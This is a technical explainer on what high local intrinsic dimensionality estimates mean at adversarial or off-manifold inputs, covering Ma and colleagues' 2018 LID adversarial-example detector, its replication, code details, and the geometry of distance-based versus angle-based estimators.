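# What a high local intrinsic dimension at an input measures: extra directions, distance from the data manifold, or low density

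## What does a dimension estimate at a single input compute?

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how data spread out around a chosen point. It depends on how fast other data points accumulate as a ball centred on that point grows, and in the simplest case it equals the number of independent directions in which the nearby data vary. The measure came from work on similarity search and outlier detection. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) then proposed using it to recognise adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Adversarial examples and other unusual inputs often have high LID, but it is less clear why. The data may vary in more directions around such an input, the input may lie some way off the data, or there may be few data points near it. A detector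 that relies on LID catches different things in each case.

### Surfaces of data

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. This number is called the ambient dimension, D. Images of handwritten digits occupy very little of the space, since almost any random setting of the pixels looks like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, ordinary data lie on or near a data manifold, a surface or set of surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define a manifold of dimension m as a smooth object on which m coordinates suffice to describe the neighbourhood of any point. For example, the curved surface of a cylinder in three-dimensional space has dimension 2, because a height and an angle fix a position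 on it.

The dimension can differ from place to place. In a cartoon example from *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024), handwritten 1s vary in tilt and form a curve, while 8s also vary in how disproportionate they are and so form a two-dimensional sheet. On this view, the LID of an image is the number of factors along which it can vary. Kamkari and colleagues stress that a point has an LID only in relation to the manifold that contains it.

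Density is the amount of probability per unit volume near a point. A sheet has zero volume in three-dimensional space, so on a manifold one measures volume within the manifold (area, for a sheet). Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a vector of activations, called its representation at that layer, and one can find neighbours using distances between representations just as well as distances between raw pixels. In either space, an adversarial example lies in an adversarial region, the connected set of inputs that the model gets wrong in the same way.

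A finite dataset has no dimension of its own. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko et al., 2025) points out that a single curve can always be drawn through all of its points. The dimension belongs to the set on which the underlying distribution lies, and it has to be inferred from the sample.

### From volumes to a growth rate

The inference relies on how volume grows with radius. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by 4, the volume of a ball by 8, and volume in m dimensions by 2^m. If m is unknown, it can be found by taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two volumes. With data, one counts points instead of measuring volumes. If 25 data points lie within distance 1 of an input and 100 lie within distance 2, the count has grown by a factor of 4, so the data look two-dimensional there.

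Nothing depends on doubling. For any two radii,

m = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(r₂ / r₁).

Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, replaced volume by probability. Let F(r) be the probability that a data point lies within distance r of the input. Put F in the place of V, let the second radius be a tiny bit larger than the first, and the quotient becomes the slope of ln F against ln r:

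ID(r) = r F′(r) / F(r).

This is the growth rate at radius r. LID is the value it approaches as r shrinks to zero, provided that it approaches one.

If data fill a flat m-dimensional patch evenly, then F(r) = c·r^m and F′(r) = c·m·r^(m−1), so ID(r) = m at every radius, as it should. The density affects only c, which cancels. Making the data ten times as dense everywhere puts ten times as many neighbours in every ball but doesn't change ID(r).

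Houle also derived the formula in a second way that doesn't involve surfaces. If someone searching for similar items widens the search radius by a small fraction, the fractional increase in probability divided by the fractional increase in radius is again r F′(r) / F(r) in the limit. Houle calls this quantity the indiscriminability of the distance. With a growth rate of 2, a radius 0.1% larger brings in about 0.2% more data. With a growth rate of 50, it brings in about 5% more, so a great many points lie at almost the same distance, and distance is a poor guide to which of them are close. A high value therefore always means that distances from the input bunch together, but it need not indicate anything about directions.

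The link with dimension is exact only in the limit. Houle proves that, for smooth distance distributions with a LID, the ratio F(r)/F(w) tends to (r/w)^LID as both radii shrink in step, which is how distances would behave on an evenly filled manifold of that dimension. The exponent need not be a whole number. Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, generate test distances by raising uniform random numbers to the power 1/m, and m = 2.5 works as well as m = 2. Huang, Campello and colleagues (2024), in *LDReg*, contrast LID with the manifold picture, in which the dimension is a whole number and any departure from the surface counts as error. LID reflects the entire local distribution "without distinguishing error", so anything that changes how probability accumulates around the input can change it.

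### The estimate, worked by hand

Nobody knows F for real images. What one has is a sample, and from it the distances r₁, r₂, …, r_k from the input to its k nearest neighbours, the last of which is the k-distance. In 2004 Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned these into an estimate by asking which m would make the observed distances most probable. Assume that the power law holds exactly out to the k-distance, so that a neighbour falls within distance r with probability (r/r_k)^m. Apart from terms that do not involve m, the log-likelihood is k ln m + m Σ ln(r_i/r_k). Its slope is zero when

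m = −[ (1/k) Σ ln(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹,

that is, minus the inverse of the mean logarithm. Amsaleg and colleagues reach the same formula from extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small observations, and Ma and colleagues use it for adversarial examples.

Suppose an input has four neighbours, at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms of each distance divided by the largest are ln(1/4) = −1.386, ln(2/4) = −0.693, ln(3/4) = −0.288 and ln(4/4) = 0. Their average is −0.592, so the LID estimate is 1/0.592, or about 1.69.

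Conventions for the divisor differ slightly. The last logarithm is always zero, so Levina and Bickel leave it out and divide by k − 1, which gives 1.27 here. They note that dividing by k − 2 instead would remove the bias in large samples, which gives 0.84. The choice matters a good deal with four neighbours but changes the result by only about 2% with a hundred. Chance has a larger effect. Even when every assumption holds, the relative error of the estimate is roughly 1/√k, or 22% with 20 neighbours and 10% with 100.

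Multiplying all four distances by ten leaves the estimate at 1.69, because the formula uses only their ratios. An input with distant neighbours can therefore get the same value as one with close neighbours. Adding 10 to each original distance instead, so that the neighbours lie at 11, 12, 13 and 14, raises the estimate to 8.5. These could be the distances from the zero end of a ruler to four of its marks, so the estimate can be 8.5 even when the whole space has one dimension. Binnie and colleagues note that estimators of this kind ignore the geometry of the surrounding space and can return more dimensions than it has.

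### A limit, and a number from a finite ball

As the ruler example shows, the estimate can be far from the true LID, which is a limit at radius zero. The estimate comes from a ball large enough to hold k data points, and the formula is right only if the growth rate stays constant out to the edge of that ball. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux explain that most dimension estimators assume the neighbours fill a flat patch evenly.

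The size of the ball depends on the number of data points n, the density at the input and the dimension, because k/n is roughly the density times the volume of the ball. Dimension has a large effect. If data evenly fill a disc of radius 1, the 1% of points nearest the centre lie within a radius of 0.1. If they evenly fill a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1, the nearest 1% lie within a radius of 0.79, which is too large to count as local. *HomID* (2025) notes that the number of data points has to grow exponentially with the dimension to keep the sampling equally dense.

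Choosing a smaller k shrinks the ball but makes the estimate noisier. As *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) describes, a larger k brings curvature, density gradients and the edges of the data into the neighbourhood, and these can push the estimate up or down. Amsaleg and colleagues found that estimates stabilise at around 100 neighbour distances, but acknowledged that so many neighbours may not fit inside a ball small enough for the theory to apply. Only a larger dataset can put more neighbours inside a ball of that size.

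Their tests on artificial surfaces show roughly how large the error is. The Swiss roll is a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, so its true dimension is 2. The average estimate was 2.49 with 1,000 data points and 1.96 with 10,000. For data in a flat 20-dimensional space, the averages were 12.4 and 14.5, still far too low with ten times the data. Levina and Bickel, who averaged over 10 to 20 neighbours, got 2.1 for the Swiss roll from 1,000 points, so the estimate depends on the settings as well as the sample.

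In another experiment, Levina and Bickel drew points with five correlated coordinates and raised the correlation until the points lay almost on a line. A sample of 100 such points looks like a line, but 2,000 points fill out the space around it, so the estimate rises. A line with noise on it is one-dimensional at a coarse scale and has more dimensions at a fine one, and neither answer is correct independently of scale.

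Kamkari and colleagues built FLIPD, an estimator that uses a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise) and replaces the radius with the amount of added noise, σ. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) proves that, for inputs on the manifold, the estimate at a given σ differs from the true dimension by at most a constant times σ², so halving a small σ cuts the error bound to a quarter. The theorem does not cover inputs off the manifold. At an off-manifold distance δ (the distance from the input to the nearest point of the manifold), no ball of radius less than δ contains any data, so F(r) is zero there. The formula still returns a number for such an input, even though the growth rate has no limit at radius zero to estimate.

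### Three readings of a high value

Amsaleg and colleagues computed estimates at 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using 1,000 neighbours for each. The mean was about 6.3, far below the ambient dimension of 784. They also examined individual points in a much larger collection of image descriptors. Points with high estimates appeared from their neighbour distances to be "in some sense outliers", while three others had nearly identical estimates despite quite dissimilar neighbour distances. High estimates therefore seem to occur at unusual points, but for some reason other than simply how far away their neighbours are. There are three possible explanations.

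A high estimate can mean that the data around the input vary in more independent directions than they do around ordinary inputs. Ma and colleagues argue that this is true of adversarial inputs. An attacker can alter every coordinate, so the altered input sits in a region with many more dimensions than the manifold it came from. Its neighbours also probably come from several manifolds, which together span more directions than any one of them.

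**Off-manifold position.** The nearby data vary in only m directions, but the input lies a distance δ from them. Every neighbour is then at least δ away, and the distances bunch together much as they did in the ruler example.

**Sparse neighbourhood.** An input on the manifold can get a high estimate if the data around it is much sparser than the data further out. To hold k neighbours, a ball around the input must grow until it reaches the denser data, where the number of neighbours rises quickly with the radius. The effect depends on the ratio of the density around the input to the density around its neighbours, because thinning the data evenly leaves the growth rate unchanged. Work on outliers treats this density ratio and LID as separate quantities. For example, *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector that estimates a density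 ratio and uses LID estimates as an ingredient.

For data that lie exactly on a manifold, the readings make different predictions.

| Reading | What the estimate should follow from input to input | If the dataset keeps growing and k stays fixed | If the input moves to the nearest point of the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra directions | The number of directions in which the neighbours spread | It settles at a high value | It stays high |
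| Off-manifold position | δ in proportion to the k-distance | It goes on rising, as the k-distance shrinks towards δ | It drops to about m |
| Sparse neighbourhood | The density ratio | It falls back to about m | Nothing changes, since δ is already zero |

More than one of these can hold for the same input. Ma and colleagues write that adversarial regions are known to have low probability, to span a contiguous space of many dimensions, and to lie close to the data manifold but off it.

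## What was first claimed about adversarial examples, and on what evidence?

Ma and colleagues first claimed that adversarial examples have high LID at ICLR in 2018. They gave theoretical reasons for the claim and built a detector that outperformed the alternatives of the time on three image datasets. In the slides for their talk, they put the claim more bluntly than in the paper, writing that an attack also changes density and uncertainty, but "fundamentally, dimensionality increases". The detector may have worked well for reasons other than the one they gave.

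### Two arguments for a high LID

One of Ma and colleagues' arguments compares the theoretical LID at a normal image with the theoretical LID at an attacked one. If a normal image x lies on a manifold S, the LID at x is the dimension of S. An attack turns x into x′, and they take the LID at x′ to be the dimension of the adversarial region around it. Attacks can generally change every coordinate, so this region should have as many dimensions as the data have coordinates. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 coordinates (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each), so the LID at x′ should be about 3,072, however few dimensions S has.

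This argument compares the set on which data lie around x with the set of inputs around x′ that the model gets wrong, whether or not any data lie there. But the set of inputs around a confidently classified x that the model gets right also has 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to any coordinate doesn't change the predicted class. LID depends on how probability accumulates around an input, and normal data put very little probability in an adversarial region. The argument would also apply to random noise, which changes every coordinate too.

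The other argument concerns the estimate, which has to come from normal images near x′. Some of these neighbours should belong to S, because x′ is still close to it. Ma and colleagues reason that if most of them did, x′ would probably not be an adversarial example. They therefore expect the neighbours to come from several manifolds and together span more dimensions than any one manifold.

The premise is plausible, at least for the later layers of a network, but the LID formula does not measure what the neighbours span. Suppose there are two manifolds. Let F₁(r) be the probability that a data point lies within distance r and belongs to one of them, and F₂(r) the same for the other. Then F = F₁ + F₂, and

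ID(r) = [F₁(r)·ID₁(r) + F₂(r)·ID₂(r)] / [F₁(r) + F₂(r)].

The growth rate for two manifolds together is a weighted average of their separate growth rates, so it can't exceed the larger one. For example, where two lines cross, the neighbours span a plane, but doubling the radius only doubles the number of neighbours on each line, so the growth rate is 1. A mixture of manifolds can give a high value only if at least one of them has a high growth rate on its own, which can happen when the input lies some way off that manifold.

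### How the detector works

Ma and colleagues trained one network each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They kept the test images that the network classified correctly and attacked them in five ways:

- FGM takes a single step in a direction that increases the model's error.
- BIM-a takes many small steps of this kind and stops at the first misclassification.
- BIM-b takes the same small steps but always completes 50 of them.
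- JSMA changes two pixels at a time, choosing those with the most influence on the prediction.
- Opt, an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

The Opt attack changed CIFAR-10 images very little. With every coordinate scaled from 0 to 1, it moved images by an average Euclidean distance of 0.37. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 coordinates, this is a change of about 0.007 in each, or less than two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

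The detector is then built up as follows.

1. Take a minibatch of 100 normal images. Make an adversarial copy of each, and a noisy copy with a random perturbation of the same size. (For JSMA, the noise alters the same number of pixels.)
2. Run all 300 images through the network and record the representation at every layer.
3. At each layer, measure the distances from each of the 300 images to the normal images in the minibatch, and compute an LID estimate from the k nearest.
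4. Train a logistic regression to tell the adversarial images from the normal and noisy ones. It gives each layer's estimate a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability.

Ma and colleagues count 26 layers in the CIFAR-10 network, including the input and steps such as pooling, so every image gets 26 estimates. They set k to 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 30 for SVHN because these values gave the best detection on the training images, not to get accurate estimates of dimension.

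They compared LID with two existing scores. Kernel density (KD) measures how close an input lies, in the last hidden layer, to the training images of its predicted class. Bayesian uncertainty (BU) measures how much the prediction varies across runs with random parts of the network switched off.

### Detection results

The table gives the AUC that Ma and colleagues report for each attack. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial image above a randomly chosen normal or noisy one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%.

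| Dataset | Attack | LID | KD | BU | KD and BU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGM | 96.89 | 78.12 | 32.37 | 82.43 |
| | BIM-a | 99.60 | 98.14 | 91.55 | 99.20 |
| | BIM-b | 99.83 | 98.61 | 25.46 | 98.81 |
| | JSMA | 92.24 | 68.77 | 88.74 | 90.12 |
| | Opt | 99.24 | 95.15 | 71.30 | 95.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGM | 82.38 | 64.92 | 70.53 | 70.40 |
| | BIM-a | 82.51 | 68.38 | 81.60 | 81.33 |
| | BIM-b | 99.78 | 98.70 | 97.32 | 98.90 |
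| | JSMA | 95.87 | 85.77 | 87.36 | 88.91 |
| | Opt | 98.94 | 91.35 | 91.39 | 93.77 |
| SVHN | FGM | 97.61 | 70.39 | 86.78 | 86.86 |
| | BIM-a | 87.55 | 77.18 | 84.07 | 83.63 |
| | BIM-b | 99.72 | 99.57 | 86.93 | 99.52 |
| | JSMA | 95.07 | 86.46 | 91.33 | 93.19 |
| | Opt | 97.60 | 87.41 | 87.13 | 90.66 |

LID came first in all 15 comparisons. For Opt on CIFAR-10 it reached 98.94%, against 91.35% for KD and 91.39% for BU. Ma and colleagues overstate the result when they write that LID won by large margins on every attack and dataset, since in four of the 15 comparisons it led the best alternative by less than one point. They also drew a figure in which two points have the same density measures but different LID estimates, to show that LID can add information beyond density.

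The size of a perturbation does not predict how easily LID detects it. On CIFAR-10, FGM moved images by 2.74 on average, more than seven times as far as Opt, but was much harder to detect, with an AUC of 82.38%. BIM-a moved them by only 0.48 and was about as hard to detect as FGM. LID can also detect attacks that change only some coordinates. The released code limits JSMA to a tenth of them, and LID still detected it on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 95.87%.

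Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, repeated the Opt test with the released models and the same settings. They got 99.05% on CIFAR-10 but only 89.19% on MNIST, ten points below the original figure. They also tried EAD, a variant of Opt that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes. On CIFAR-10 they got 82.22% or 93.85%, depending on how EAD chose among its candidate images, even though they had trained the detector on the same attack. The AUC also tended to fall for adversarial examples that the model misclassifies with high confidence. Ma and colleagues responded with new results on CIFAR-10 networks that use batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, and reported 98.85% for EAD. The detector's performance therefore depends a good deal on the network.

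### Where in the network the estimates separate

Ma and colleagues also tested the estimates from each layer separately, using the Opt attack on CIFAR-10. Adversarial images did not stand out at the input or in the convolutional layers, which make up the first two thirds of the network. They began to stand out in the dense layers near the end, and stood out most at the final softmax layer, which converts the network's output into ten class probabilities. The estimates for normal and noisy images were so similar at this last layer that their plotted curves coincide.

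The softmax layer is a strange place to find extra dimensions, because its ten coordinates always sum to 1 and so can span at most nine dimensions. The argument about adversarial regions relies on the attacker's freedom to change 3,072 input coordinates, yet the estimates don't separate adversarial examples from normal ones at the input. Even so, *GradID* (2025), a paper on detecting attacks from a network's gradients, still calls it a common hypothesis that adversarial examples have a higher local dimension in input space.

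The estimates at the input layer do not refute the hypothesis either, because at this scale they could hardly detect such a change. If an attack moves an image by 0.37, its distance to any other image changes by at most 0.37. Two photographs that differ by a tenth of the brightness scale in every coordinate are 5.5 apart. The attack therefore barely changes the distances to the image's neighbours or the estimate computed from them.

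The comparison includes noisy copies because a detector should not flag harmless noise as an attack, and at the softmax layer the LID estimate passes this test. But by the argument about adversarial regions, noise should also have raised the LID, because it changes every coordinate. A simpler explanation is that the network gives a slightly noisy image almost the same class probabilities as the original, so the noisy copy barely moves at the softmax layer. An adversarial example must move there, since its predicted class is different. The control therefore matches the size of the two perturbations in pixels, but the adversarial one is much larger at the softmax layer, where the LID estimates separate.

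Noise that does disturb a representation can also raise the LID estimate. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026), a team that included two of the 2018 authors, tested this on 918 speech recordings in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*. They added either background noise or an attack of matching energy, and estimated LID across the 12 layers of two speech models. In WavLM, attacks always raised the average estimate more than noise did. In wav2vec 2.0, the sound of many people talking raised it by 7.51 when the noise was as strong as the speech, while an attack on the transcription raised it by 6.21. Those figures use a neighbourhood size, k, chosen separately for each condition. With k fixed at 50, the attack raised the estimate by 9.57 and the noise by 5.88, so the ranking depends on k.

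Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues conclude that high LID is not unique to attacks. They interpret it as a sign of a less compact or more complex neighbourhood, "not as a direct measurement of global manifold dimension". However, they measured distances among recordings that all had the same kind of perturbation, whereas the 2018 detector measures distances to normal images only.

### Twenty neighbours out of a hundred

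With k = 20 and a minibatch of 100 normal images, the neighbourhood around an input is hardly local, because it includes a fifth of the sample. If the data evenly filled a 20-dimensional ball, the 20% of points closest to the centre would extend 92% of the way to the edge. Removing misclassified images left about 8,500 CIFAR-10 test images, so the 20th neighbour in a minibatch would typically rank around 1,700th among all of them.

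Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is unstable on such small samples, but argue that the trained classifier more than compensates for this. That is a reasonable defence of the detector, but it doesn't make the estimates better measurements of dimension. Amsaleg (2022) says in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities* that existing estimators generally need neighbourhoods of hundreds of points to converge, which is more than the whole minibatch of 100 images. Using 1,000 images instead improved the best AUC, but Ma and colleagues varied k between 10% and 90% of the larger minibatch, so the neighbourhood still contained at least a tenth of the sample.

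The problem is worse because each of the three datasets has ten classes. A minibatch of 100 contains roughly ten images of each class, so about half of any image's 20 nearest neighbours must come from other classes. In the late layers, where the network has separated the classes, the estimate therefore depends heavily on the gaps between them.

An idealised example shows how much this can matter at the softmax layer. Suppose the network is almost certain about every normal image. For a given normal image, the nine others of the same class then lie at a distance of, say, 0.01, and the remaining 90 lie at √2, or about 1.41. With k = 20, the formula averages nine logarithms of −4.95 and eleven zeros, so the LID estimate is 0.45.

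An adversarial example with a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes lies 0.71 from the 20 normal images in those classes and 1.22 from the other 80. The released code skips the nearest image, which leaves 19 neighbours at 0.71 and one at 1.22, and gives an estimate of about 1.9. The estimate has more than quadrupled, although the normal images still form the same ten tight clusters and vary in no new direction. One could also have recognised this input by its two equal probabilities, without estimating dimension.

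The example fits the Opt attack best. The released code runs Opt at a confidence setting of 0, so the attack only has to raise the target class's score to match the highest score among the other classes. The smallest change that does this leaves the image near the boundary between two classes. The example does not explain the results for BIM-b, which usually moves images well past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, LID detected BIM-b better than Opt, at 99.78%, but KD did nearly as well on BIM-b, at 98.70%.

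### The neighbour that the code leaves out

Every adversarial example in these tests has its own source image in the minibatch, and the written algorithm does not make clear whether the source counts as a neighbour. The code, released as *lid adversarial subspace detection* (Ma 2018), sorts the distances from each input to the 100 normal images, discards the smallest and uses the next k. The source is therefore excluded when it is the nearest image. The public version dates from September 2018 and its networks differ slightly from those in the paper, but it presumably handles neighbours in the same way.

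The code discards the smallest distance. This is correct for a normal image, whose smallest distance is the zero distance to itself. For an adversarial example, the code discards the nearest normal image, which in the early layers is almost certainly the source, the image it was made from. The adversarial example and its source then have the same 99 candidate neighbours at nearly the same distances, so their estimates must be similar. In the late layers, the attack may have moved the representation closer to images of another class. In that case the code discards a genuine neighbour, and the source stays in the calculation if it is among the next 20.

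Discarding the nearest genuine neighbour raises the estimate, because that neighbour contributes the most negative logarithm. Suppose an input has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The nearest four give an estimate of 1.69, as in the earlier example, but the farthest four give 2.42. The effect shrinks as k grows, and is about 16% at k = 20 if the data evenly fill a flat patch. The random error of the estimate is about 22%, so this bias could produce an AUC of roughly 67% in a single layer even if all inputs had the same LID.

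That is far too small to explain the detector's success, but it favours the detector in the layers where the estimates separate. It mostly doesn't affect the noisy copies, which tend to stay closest to their sources. It would disappear in real use, because Ma and colleagues would take the minibatch for a new input from the training images. The source would then be absent, and the code would discard a real neighbour for both normal and adversarial inputs.

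### What the classifier contributes

The AUCs in the table come from a weighted sum of the estimates from all layers, with weights learned from examples of the attack. A weight can be negative, so a *low* estimate in some layer may count as a sign of an attack. KD and BU provide only one number each, so a logistic regression on either can only keep the order of the inputs or reverse it.

In another experiment on CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues trained the detectors on FGM and tested them on the other attacks. KD's AUC on Opt was 91.22%, almost the same as the 91.35% it reached when trained on Opt itself. LID's AUC fell from 98.94% to 93.32%, which cut its lead over KD from 7.6 points to 2.1, so much of its advantage on Opt came from weights fitted to that attack. BU's AUC on BIM-b fell from 97.32% to 2.65%, meaning that it almost always rated BIM-b images as less likely to be adversarial than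 non-adversarial ones. This happened because the model is less certain than usual about FGM images and more certain about BIM-b images. KD lost nine points on BIM-b, which is hard to explain for a detector that uses a single score. Ma and colleagues infer from the LID results that the regions found by different attacks have similar dimensional properties, but the KD results would equally justify inferring that those regions have similar density.

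The speech experiments show more directly that a classifier can detect attacks without their estimates being consistently higher. At one of the lower noise levels, the attack on wav2vec 2.0's transcriptions raised the average estimate by only 0.27, while background voices raised it by 0.60 and a single competing speaker by 0.96. A logistic regression on the 12 layer estimates still distinguished the attack from the noise with an AUC of 99%. It probably relied on how the estimates varied from layer to layer, since both kinds of voices had a higher average than the attack.

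Ma and colleagues ran one test that targeted the LID estimates themselves. They modified Opt to look for adversarial examples with low LID at the layer just before softmax, and used a detector that relied on this layer alone. The attack failed for all the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images. On their slides, they take this to mean that adversarial examples with low dimensionality are difficult to generate. However, Ma's code divides each LID estimate by the square root of the sum of the squared estimates in its batch before adding it to the attack's objective. Halving every estimate in the batch leaves the result unchanged, so lowering them all by the same proportion does not improve the objective. The failure of this version of the attack is therefore weak evidence that attacks cannot produce low estimates.

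## Why does a point off the data manifold look high-dimensional?

An adversarial example's position alone can give it a high LID estimate, although Ma and colleagues expected the high LID to come from the region around it. From a point some way off a flat sheet of data, all the nearby data are at almost the same distance. The LID formula gives a high number when distances are nearly equal, even though the data in the sheet vary in only two directions.

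### Lifting an input off a sheet

In an earlier example, an input had four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its LID estimate was 1.69. Suppose the input and its neighbours lie on a flat sheet, and only the input moves, straight up by 3. By Pythagoras's theorem, a neighbour at distance s along the sheet is now √(s² + 3²) away. The four distances become 3.16, 3.61, 4.24 and 5, and the estimate rises to 4.2. If the input is instead 10 above the sheet, the distances are 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 and 10.77, and the estimate is about 26.

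The input and the sheet fit into three-dimensional space, so 26 can't be a number of directions. It comes from the ratios between the distances to the input's neighbours. On the sheet, the farthest neighbour was four times as far away as the nearest, but from a height of 10 it is only 7% farther than the nearest. Similarly, every house in a village is about ten kilometres from an aircraft flying ten kilometres above it.

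Adding 10 to each distance, as in the ruler example, raised the estimate only to 8.5 because the nearest and farthest neighbours still differed by 3. Lifting the input by 10 cuts that difference to 0.72, so the distances bunch together much more.

### The growth rate at a distance from the manifold

The general formula is worked out here and does not come from a published paper, but it needs little beyond Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose that the data evenly fill a flat manifold of dimension m and that the input lies at an off-manifold distance δ. Call the nearest point of the manifold the foot. A data point at distance s from the foot is √(s² + δ²) from the input. The data within distance r of the input are therefore the data within √(r² − δ²) of the foot. On an evenly filled manifold, probability grows as the m-th power of the radius around the foot, so for r greater than δ

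F(r) = c (r² − δ²)^(m/2),

and for smaller r, F(r) = 0. The growth rate is the slope of ln F(r) against ln r. Since ln F(r) = ln c + (m/2) ln(r² − δ²), the slope is m r² / (r² − δ²), or

ID(r) = m / (1 − δ²/r²).

When δ = 0, the growth rate is m, as before. When δ > 0, it exceeds m at every radius, by 1% at r = 10δ and by a third at r = 2δ. At r = 1.1δ it is 5.8 times m, and at r = 1.01δ it is 51 times m. The growth rate can exceed the ambient dimension D because D does not appear in the formula.

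A general rule that Houle proved in 2015 gives the same result. If a function g changes every distance x into g(x), the old growth rate at x equals the new growth rate at g(x) multiplied by x g′(x) / g(x). Here g(s) = √(s² + δ²), and the last factor is 1 − δ²/r². This derivation does not require the data to fill the manifold evenly. An uneven density changes the growth rate around the foot, and moving the input off the manifold then divides that rate by 1 − δ²/r².

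Houle also lists the case in which every distance grows by a constant c, which multiplies the growth rate by 1 + c/s. Moving the input off the manifold multiplies it by 1 + (δ/s)². Because δ/s is squared, small displacements barely change the growth rate and large ones change it greatly. If δ is a tenth of s, the growth rate rises by 1%, whereas adding δ to every distance would raise it by 10%. If δ is ten times s, moving the input off the manifold multiplies the growth rate by 101, and adding δ to every distance multiplies it by 11.

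The effect can be weak among raw pixels. The Opt attack changes a CIFAR-10 image by 0.37 on average. Even if that change moved the image straight off the manifold, the growth rate at a radius of 5.5, the distance between the two photographs in the earlier example, would rise by less than 0.5 per cent. The formula is therefore consistent with Ma and colleagues' finding that these attacked images do not stand out at the input layer. In a later layer, the displacement can be much larger relative to the distances between neighbours.

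Real manifolds curve, and for most curved surfaces the formula is an approximation that works only while the surface is nearly flat out to radius r. It is exact for data spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, because probability around the foot grows with the square of the straight-line distance, as it does on a plane. At the centre of the sphere, all the data are equally far away, so every logarithm in the LID estimate is zero and the estimate divides by zero.

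### What the estimate becomes for a plane

The LID estimate uses the distances to all k neighbours, so it doesn't equal the growth rate at any one radius. For a plane, its value is easy to work out. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the squared distances from the input to its neighbours are spread evenly between δ² and r_k², where r_k is the k-distance. Write a for δ²/r_k². Averaging the logarithms over that range and taking minus the inverse gives

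2(1 − a) / (1 − a + a ln a).

This is the value that the estimate approaches with a large number of neighbours at a fixed ratio of δ to the k-distance.

| δ as a fraction of the k-distance | Growth rate at the k-distance | LID estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |
| 0.99 | 100.5 | 200 |

When δ is 0.9 of the k-distance, all the neighbours lie between 0.9 and 1 times the k-distance from the input. This narrow range of distances produces an estimate of 19.7, although the data lie on a two-dimensional plane and the input is just a point above it.

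The estimate is higher than the growth rate at the k-distance because it also includes the higher growth rates at smaller radii. With many neighbours, it is the harmonic mean (the inverse of the average inverse) of the growth rates at the neighbours' distances. For a plane, the estimate rises from 2 to 4 when δ reaches about 53% of the k-distance.

The size of the increase also depends on the manifold's dimension. With δ at half the k-distance, the estimate is 2.5 for a line, 3.7 for a plane and 27.4 for a 20-dimensional manifold. The proportional increase is smaller in 20 dimensions because most of the neighbours lie near the edge of the ball, where the growth rate is least affected. The absolute increase is larger, at 7.4 compared with 1.5 for the line.

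These calculations depend only on the ratio of δ to the k-distance. The estimate for a fixed input can therefore change when k changes or the dataset grows. Two inputs at the same distance from the manifold can also get very different estimates if one lies above a more densely sampled part of it.

The formula shows that being off the manifold is enough to give a point a high estimate. Whether adversarial examples get their high estimates this way depends on where they lie, which can't be determined from geometry alone.

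### Measuring the directions separately

An estimator that uses angles and ignores distances gives a very different answer for such inputs. The estimator in *ABID* (Thordsen and Schubert, 2020) draws an arrow from the input to each of its k nearest neighbours and takes the cosine of the angle between every pair of arrows. If the neighbours surround the input evenly in m dimensions, the mean squared cosine is 1/m, so its inverse is an estimate of m. Thordsen and Schubert prove that this estimate, unlike the distance-based one, cannot exceed the number of dimensions that the arrows span.

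They compare the two estimators on a two-dimensional set of points with one outlying point. The distance-based estimate at the outlying point is about 9.78, "as all distances are very close". The angle-based estimate is about 1.18, because the neighbours all lie in a narrow cone. The outlying point is in the same plane as the data, so an extra dimension cannot explain the high distance-based estimate. A gap between the input and the data is enough to raise that estimate, whether the gap is within the plane or out of it.

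Thordsen and Schubert also show that as an input moves away from a flat surface, the arrows to its neighbours become nearly parallel and the angle-based estimate tends to 1. They argue that 1 is the more appropriate answer, since the data are then concentrated in a single distant area.

The same averages as before give the angle-based estimate for the input above a plane. At heights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of the k-distance, the angle-based estimate is 2.2, 2.8 and 1.2, while the distance-based estimate is 2.1, 3.7 and 19.7. The angle-based estimate rises at first because the arrows point down towards the plane as well as along it, which adds a third direction in which the data themselves do not vary. The arrows span at most three dimensions at any height, while the distance-based estimate keeps rising as the input moves higher.

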